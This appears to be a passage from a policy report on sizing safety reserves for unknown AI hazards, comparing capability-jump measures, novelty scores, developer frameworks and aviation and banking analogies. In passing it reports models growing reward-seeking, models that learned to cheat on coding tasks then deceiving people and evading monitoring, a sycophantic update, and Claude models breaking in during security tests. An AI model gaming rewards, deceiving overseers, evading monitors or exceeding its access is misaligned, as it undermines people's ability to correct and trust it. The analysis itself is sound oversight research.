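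oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, shown here with their release dates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 |

To turn these into reserves, we can measure each jump J from GPT-4o and use an additive rule, with a reserve of 1 + J. To put the two measures on a common scale, suppose that a difference of 0.014 in loss or 5 index points counts as a jump of 1. GPT-4.5 then has a jump of 2 on both measures.

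| Model | Jump by loss | Reserve | Jump by index | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0 | 1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-4.5 gets the largest reserve under the loss-based rule and the smallest under the index-based one. A different scale would change the sizes of the reserves but not their order under either rule. The two measures also disagree for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

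Loss and the index diverge even more if the jump is measured from the best earlier model. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 5.5 points below o1 on the index, so it wasn't a jump at all by that measure. Two months later, o3 set a new high on the index with a higher loss than GPT-4.5.

The loss-based rule looks worse in this example because pretraining loss can't reflect changes that happen during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues found one such change in o3, which became more reward-seeking over the course of reinforcement learning, at least without safety training.

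The two measures have also disagreed over longer periods. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, as thezvi points out, but Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 152. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell faster from early 2026, by 0.156 a year compared with 0.022 a year before. Yet neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at that time, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which can raise test scores with little change in loss.

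Some of the sudden fall in loss may have been delayed progress. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefits of two years of research at once. If so, the fall is weak evidence that AI research has sped up. But the reserve should depend on how far a model is from those people have already operated, whether the developer covered that distance in two years or two months.

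### How a developer could shrink the jump

A developer that wants a small reserve has an incentive to report a small jump, and it can do so under any of the measures.

| Measure | When a figure is available | How to make the jump look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distil the model from a larger one, or classify some of the work as something other than training |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast before training, then after pretraining | Change the test format, or save useful data for a later stage |
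| Capability index | Late in training | Give the model less time to think, or choose tests that hide its gains |
| Task length | Late in training | Give the model poor tools or a small budget |

For compute, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that would still work if companies redescribed their activities to avoid it. The definition counts unclear cases as capabilities activities, because wrongly including harmless research does less damage than missing work that makes models more capable.

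A reserve could follow the same principle by using whichever measure shows the largest jump. In the OpenAI example, o1 and o3 would then get the larger reserves that the index requires. A developer would have to manipulate all four measures to get a smaller reserve, but the largest measure would also tend to overstate the jump. If each measure had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the largest of the four would be about 1 unit too high on average, and the formula 1 + J would add that excess to the reserve even if no one had manipulated the measures.

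### Size and novelty

Even a perfect measure of a jump's size would leave out part of what's relevant to setting the reserve. Suppose two new models each gain an average of 5 percentage points across ten tests. One gains 5 points on every test, while the other gains 50 points on one test and nothing on the rest. The jumps are the same size, but the second model has probably learned to do something its predecessor couldn't.

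Real models also show the difference. GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger model made by familiar methods. o1 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but came from a new emphasis on reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored only 3 points above 3.5 Sonnet, yet Anthropic launched it with a trial feature that let it operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. A model that can operate a computer can do harm in ways a chatbot can't, whatever its score.

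The formula behind the index predicts how well a model with a given capability should do on each test, so developers can look for new skills by comparing those predictions with the model's actual scores. If the formula predicts 40% and the model gets 90%, the model may have a new skill, and the developer should find out what else the model can do with it. But this method can only reveal skills used in the tests the model takes, so an ability nobody has thought to test would still go unnoticed.

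### What a novelty score would contain

A novelty score could instead ask what has changed about the model and its use. This illustration gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four changes, for a maximum of 8:

- **Training method:** 0 if unchanged, 1 if the developer uses a familiar method at a much larger scale, and 2 if the method is new.
- **Autonomy:** 0 if people supervise the model as before, 1 if it works alone for much longer, and 2 if it makes a new kind of decision without approval.
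- **Tools:** 0 if unchanged, 1 if it gets more tools of a familiar kind, and 2 if it gets a new kind, such as control of laboratory equipment.
- **Setting:** 0 if unchanged, 1 if many more people use it in familiar ways, and 2 if it has a new role, such as running a power grid.

Suppose the margin ratio is half the score, with a minimum of 0.25, and the target is 10 units. The rule would then treat five imaginary releases as follows.

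| Release | Novelty score | Margin ratio | Assessed risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 0 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Much larger model, same methods | 1 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Same size, new training method | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Old model running a power grid (autonomy 1, tools 2, setting 2) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| New in all four ways | 8 | 4 | 2 |

An old model put in charge of a power grid has a capability jump of zero, but it needs a larger reserve than a much bigger chatbot. A developer chooses the training method, tools and setting, so it can work out most of the score before training ends.

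The weights are arbitrary, though, and adding the parts together may be wrong. New tools and greater autonomy are probably more dangerous together than separately, because a model can then use the tools without anyone watching. The score also gives little weight to the size of the jump, so a huge jump by familiar methods would get only a small reserve. A better version would include size as a fifth part.

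### Whether novelty scores predict surprises

No known published study has checked whether a novelty score predicts unforeseen AI hazards. The closest evidence from engineering is the satellite study by MacKenzie and Burgess, which linked new design to mass growth, but mass is much easier to measure than danger. The NASA margin ratios concern danger, but Benjamin and colleagues chose them after they knew how each vehicle had performed.

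In AI, the evidence is strongest for including the training method. OpenAI's index scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024) suggests that both accelerations may reflect the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a new method can change what models can do faster than past trends suggest, though this doesn't show that the method brought unforeseen hazards.

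There is some evidence of those too. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is another example. Its capability jump was close to zero, but it used a new training signal, so a novelty score would at least have marked it as more than routine. But such matches are easy to find in hindsight, and many other updates with new training signals probably caused no trouble.

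A novelty score would have helped less with the break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's security tests. The models were not supposed to have internet access, so anyone scoring them beforehand would have put 0 for new tools. The score depends on what the developer thinks it has built, and some of the worst surprises happen because the developer is wrong about that. An independent tester could check the actual connections and permissions before assigning the score.

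To test the score, people who don't know how past releases turned out could score them from documents written before launch. Researchers could then check whether the scores predict later surprises better than an index alone. If the true correlation between scores and surprises were 0.3, researchers would need about 45 releases to distinguish it from zero at two standard errors, and more to show that the score predicts better than the index.

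## Should frontier releases carry larger reserves than incremental ones?

AI developers and the European Union already have rules that require different amounts of testing for frontier and incremental releases, but none of these rules sets aside a larger reserve for a bigger jump. A reserve that grew with the jump would give developers a reason to split one big release into several small ones. If releases came quickly, unknown risk could also build up faster than people learned about the models.

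### What triggers a fuller assessment

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest two-tier rule. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company assesses whether the model is near any "critical capability level", the point at which it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff look at the new version's origin, size, scores on general tests and the kinds of data it handles. Releases to a few trusted testers can skip the full assessment.

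Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't address. That covers every frontier model it plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. It also covers an old model made available in a new way, such as when OpenAI publishes the weights or lets customers train it further.

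Incremental updates and distilled models get the same treatment if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This rule is slightly circular, because thorough testing is one of the main ways to discover such an increase. Without one, a model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from a model below its High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures.

OpenAI may soon replace this framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, and in late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new safety-case practices. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

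Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on 2 December, so Anthropic's trigger is still a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic has a similar rule for models used only by its staff. If it determines that one could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than every model it has analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It can assess similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

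Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic did a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computation) or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The current version has no numerical trigger.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lets a developer skip some steps, such as independent outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with acceptable risks. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference between the models that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant light tests, apart from a negligible margin of error.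 This test is stricter than the ones the companies use, because most updates are supposed to score higher.

### Margins in the current rules

Of these four sets of rules, only the EU Code requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the danger, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model may improve after the assessment, or testers may fail to bring out everything it can do. Developers can also consider how accurate similar past assessments were, which is close to how Benjamin and colleagues derived their margin ratios for NASA.

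The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or require it to grow with the capability jump. The margin applies to the risks a developer has identified and to the overall risk. A developer could include an amount for hazards missing from its list, but the Code doesn't specifically require this.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Code and with California law, gives an example of a margin in practice. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. OpenAI had a chance to do this with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it warned about the model on 7 August, after only a few days of test results and 25 days before it confirmed the Critical abilities in September.

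That margin is sensible for cyberattack, but it works only if somebody has already defined a threshold. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if people can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the ability involved. Google DeepMind bases its critical levels on the main foreseeable routes to harm, and treats a model that reaches none of them as acceptable. Both companies look for new categories of danger, but neither sets a margin for dangers it hasn't found.

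Google DeepMind has what it calls a "safety buffer". An alert threshold below each critical level is meant to warn staff if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, staff can test more often or move the threshold. The buffer therefore responds to the pace of progress, as a growing reserve would, but it is a margin of capability in a few known areas rather than a reserve for unknown hazards.

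Anthropic's original 2023 policy set a buffer of this kind at a sixfold gap in effective compute between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. A new assessment was due after every fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 for errors. Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods couldn't predict one confidently. Anthropic dropped the number that month.

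Anthropic thought the risk from this was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Its experience is a problem for anyone who wants a numerical reserve. Anthropic gave up after about a year of trying to set a margin for dangers it had already named, which should be easier than setting one for unnamed dangers.

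The August risk report does consider one kind of unknown hazard, "unknown severe pervasive misalignment." Anthropic argues that this is very unlikely in the models the report covers, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000 a year and the safeguards would work 70% of the time. The remaining risk is then 30 units of 1 in 100,000, three times the target of 10 used in earlier examples. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100,000 a year, the remaining risk is only 0.3 units. As with Anthropic's overall risk ratings, readers can't tell from the words alone whether any reserve would be large enough.

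### How aviation regulators respond to novelty

When a manufacturer seeks approval for a new or changed design, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides how much of the evidence to check itself, which it calls its level of involvement. The decision depends partly on the likelihood of an "unidentified non-compliance", meaning a breach of the safety requirements that the manufacturer has missed. Under its guidance, EASA estimates this likelihood from the design and the manufacturer's record.

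| Manufacturer's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High performance | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Medium performance | Low | Medium | High |
| Low or unknown performance | Medium | High | High |

EASA combines the likelihood with how critical the feature is to safety, which gives four classes. It leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer in the lowest class and does much more itself in the highest.

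A manufacturer with an excellent record gets a medium rating for a novel and complex design, the same rating an unknown manufacturer gets for a simple and familiar one. A new frontier model would usually count as novel and complex. Its developer might also count as unknown, because no company has a long record of running systems that capable.

Greater novelty brings more scrutiny in aviation, much as it does under the AI policies, but the limits on risk stay the same. A new airliner must meet the same numerical limit on catastrophic failures as an updated one. If existing standards don't cover a novel feature, EASA writes special conditions for it.

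This approach suits aviation better than AI. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations, so a thorough search is likely to find most of what is wrong with a new aircraft. The same effort would probably miss more problems in a new AI model. That is a good reason to give frontier releases a larger reserve as well as more testing, at least until developers can show that the extra testing finds most of the extra hazards.

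Scrutiny based on novelty can also fail if people treat a risky change as routine. Boeing's 737 MAX was an update to a design from the 1960s, and its new flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An international panel of aviation authorities later recommended that regulators evaluate every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. For an AI update, that would mean evaluating the model together with its tools, permissions and monitors.

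### Splitting one jump into several

If the reserve grows with the jump, a developer could try to shrink it by releasing the same improvement in stages. Suppose the developer can reach the same level through one release with a jump of 4 or four releases with a jump of 1 each. The next table illustrates how this choice affects the reserve under three formulas, in units of 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Formula | One jump of 4 | Four steps, reserves added up | Four steps, latest step only |
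|---|---|---|---|
| U = J | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| U = J² | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| U = 1 + J | 5 | 8 | 2 |

If the reserve is proportional to the jump, four steps require the same total reserve as one. If it rises with the square of the jump, splitting the jump into four cuts the total from 16 units to 4. With a target of 10, the developer couldn't make the jump in one release but could easily make it in four. Under the third formula, splitting raises the total from 5 to 8 because each of the four releases adds the fixed unit.

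Splitting a capability jump into smaller steps is advantageous under all three formulas if only the latest step counts, even though each model replaces the one before. The earlier novelty-weighted example allowed 8/J units of assessed risk for a jump of size J. Under that rule, a model with 5 units fails if it arrives in a single jump of 4, where the limit is 2, but passes if it arrives as the last of four jumps of 1, where the limit is 8.

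The remedy is to measure the jump from the last model that people have operated long enough to understand, which may be several releases back. Suppose that takes six months, and a developer keeps releasing models with a step of 1 each. In this illustration, the measured jump and the room for assessed risk soon settle at these values:

| Months between releases | Jump from the last well-understood model | Assessed risk allowed |
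|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 |

A developer that makes four steps in four months gains nothing, because its fourth model still counts as a jump of 4.

Defenders of small steps can reply that a rule should reward them, since people can find and fix one model's problems before the next arrives, and engineers have fewer changes to investigate when something goes wrong. These are good arguments for a discount, and the table includes one. A developer that waits six months between steps has room for 8 units of assessed risk, while one that releases every month has room for 1.3. The discount depends on the time available for observation, so a developer can't get it just by labeling one large change as four small ones.

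The six-month figure is arbitrary, and time alone is a poor measure of experience. A model that a handful of people used for a year may be less well understood than one that millions used for a month. Aviation regulators let twin-engined airliners fly far from the nearest airport based partly on how reliably the aircraft and its engines have performed in service. A rule for AI could also use a model's record in service instead of its age.

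Aviation rules also prevent splitting more directly. When regulators decide whether a change to an aircraft is big enough to require meeting newer safety standards, they consider the cumulative effect of earlier related changes. If a manufacturer increases an aircraft's weight by 15%, then 10%, then 5%, without having to meet newer standards along the way, it has to treat the last change as part of an increase of about a third (1.15 × 1.10 × 1.05 ≈ 1.33).

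Some AI policies go partway towards this. Google DeepMind compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, so a series of small, unassessed updates will eventually count as a large change. Anthropic similarly compares new models with those it has publicly analysed. But under both policies, the baseline can move as soon as the company finishes an assessment, even if hardly anyone has used the model.

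A fixed baseline is harder to get around, because splitting a large jump into smaller releases doesn't help a developer avoid it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, for example, it committed to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. After a few generations, though, every new frontier model exceeds the baseline, and the rule no longer separates large jumps from small ones.

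OpenAI's danger thresholds don't depend on the previous model, so OpenAI can't avoid them by splitting a large capability jump into several small releases. A model that can break into well-protected systems is rated Critical whether it took one release or ten to reach that capability. Thresholds work only for dangers that somebody has described. For unknown hazards, the best available evidence is how much a model differs from models people already understand, so someone has to choose which models to use as the baseline.

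### When releases come faster than experience

Even if a developer doesn't split up its releases, frequent releases can build up unknown risk. In this illustration, each release adds 2 to the margin ratio, and the total halves every six months as people find and fix problems. With quarterly releases, about 71% of the ratio remains when the next model arrives. The ratio is 2 after the first release, 2 × 0.71 + 2 = 3.4 after the second and 5.1 after the fourth. It levels off at 6.8.

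If releases are s months apart, the ratio just after each one settles at

m = 2 / (1 − (1/2)^(s/6))

The next table applies this to a target of 10 units.

| Months between releases | Margin ratio just after a release | Share of target held in reserve | Assessed risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 80% | 2 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 87% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 95% | 0.5 |

Under this rule, the reserve also limits how often a developer can release models. A developer that can't get its assessed risk below 2 units can release a model only every six months. At 3 units the wait is about 17 months, and at 1 unit it is a little under ten weeks.

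Quarterly releases are a plausible assumption. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could release better models more often than ever, because new reasoning methods needed less training to produce new abilities. It planned to keep pace by using automated tests, backed by periodic deeper checks. Automated tests can make an assessment faster, but gaining experience with the model in ordinary use still takes just as long.

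Adding 2 for every release is unfair to developers that take small steps. If the addition instead scales with the size of the step, a developer that makes one large release each year adds 2 to the ratio, and a developer that divides the same progress into four releases adds 0.5 each time. The second developer's ratio settles at 1.7 just after each release, so its reserve peaks at 63% of the target, compared with 73% for the first. Averaged over the year, the ratio is about 1.4 for both, because they add the same amount of novelty and it declines at the same rate, so splitting the release doesn't remove any of the unknown risk.

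Whether ratios should add up depends on whether an old model's flaws persist in its replacement. Retiring a model removes flaws that exist only in that model, but flaws in the training method, monitoring or security arrangements also affect the new one. For example, the setup error behind the break-ins by Claude models could have affected any capable model that Anthropic tested in the same way. So some of the old ratio should carry over, but nobody has measured how much.

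The decline could also be slower than in the example. People mostly stop learning about a model when they move to its successor, so frequent releases may reduce how much they learn about each one. If the ratio took a year to halve, quarterly releases would need a reserve of 93% of the target.

### Low scores and a floor under the reserve

A developer can also get a smaller reserve by scoring its own model as less novel than it is. Mehta's proposed AI safety buffers would make this harder, because in-house testing would count for less and vague disclosure would trigger worst-case assumptions.

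Mehta's main score could still be open to another form of splitting, because it is proportional to an agent's reach. The earlier research agent had a cautious score of 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. If the company replaces it with two agents that each have half the reach, each scores 3.2 × 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold. Together they can affect just as many systems, so a regulator would have to add up the scores of related agents.

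Bank regulators had a similar problem with self-assessment. With a supervisor's approval, large banks can use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, and a lower figure means they need less capital. Different banks' models gave very different results for similar assets. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, so a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the amount given by a standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

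An AI reserve could have the same kind of floor. Suppose a standard formula gives a frontier release a margin ratio of 4, but the developer's own analysis gives 0.25. The next table shows the effect of a 72.5% floor with a target of 10 units. The last column shows the true risk if the standard ratio of 4 is right and the developer uses all the room its reserve leaves.

| Rule | Reserve | Assessed risk allowed | True risk |
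|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own ratio, no floor | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Floor on the reserve (72.5% of 8 units) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 21 |
| Floor on the ratio (72.5% of 4) | 7.4 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Standard ratio | 8 | 2 | 10 |

A floor on the ratio protects much better than a floor on the reserve at the same percentage, because a small cut in a large reserve causes a big cut in the ratio it covers.

The floor also has drawbacks. If the developer is right that its ratio is 0.25, a floor on the ratio cuts its room from 8 units to 2.6. The developer would also have little reason to reduce its unknown risk further, because better monitoring wouldn't shrink its reserve. And the floor is only as good as the standard formula, which for AI would have to start from judgement. The 72.5% figure was a compromise among bank regulators, so it doesn't show what percentage would be right for AI.

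### Who should set the novelty score

Developers decide for themselves how different a new model is. Anthropic determines whether its model is "significantly more capable", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the reviewers don't judge the substance of its decisions. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders settles unclear cases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that framework, describes it as an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

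The developer knows the most about the model but also has the most to gain from a low score. In aviation, the manufacturer proposes how to classify each part of the work, and EASA decides. An AI developer could supply the facts about training methods, tools, permissions and intended use, and embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could check those facts and assign the score. The evaluators should assign it before they see the assessed risk, so that nobody can work backwards to a score that would let the release pass.

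A regulator should then decide how large a reserve each score requires. Evaluators can judge whether a training method is new, but how much protection the public should have against unknown hazards is a political choice. The reserve for a given score also has to be the same for every developer, or companies will look for the most lenient evaluator.

Embedded evaluators may hesitate to block an important release if they depend on the company for access or money. The regulator could appoint them and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. It could also have a second team score a random sample of releases, and use the higher score whenever the two teams disagree.

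The score should be open to revision after release, because some of the facts behind it will turn out to be wrong. If testers find that a supposedly routine update has a major new ability, its reserve should rise immediately, and the developer may have to restrict the model until its assessed risk fits within the room left by the larger reserve. The mistake should also count against the developer when evaluators score its next release, as a poor record does in EASA's table.
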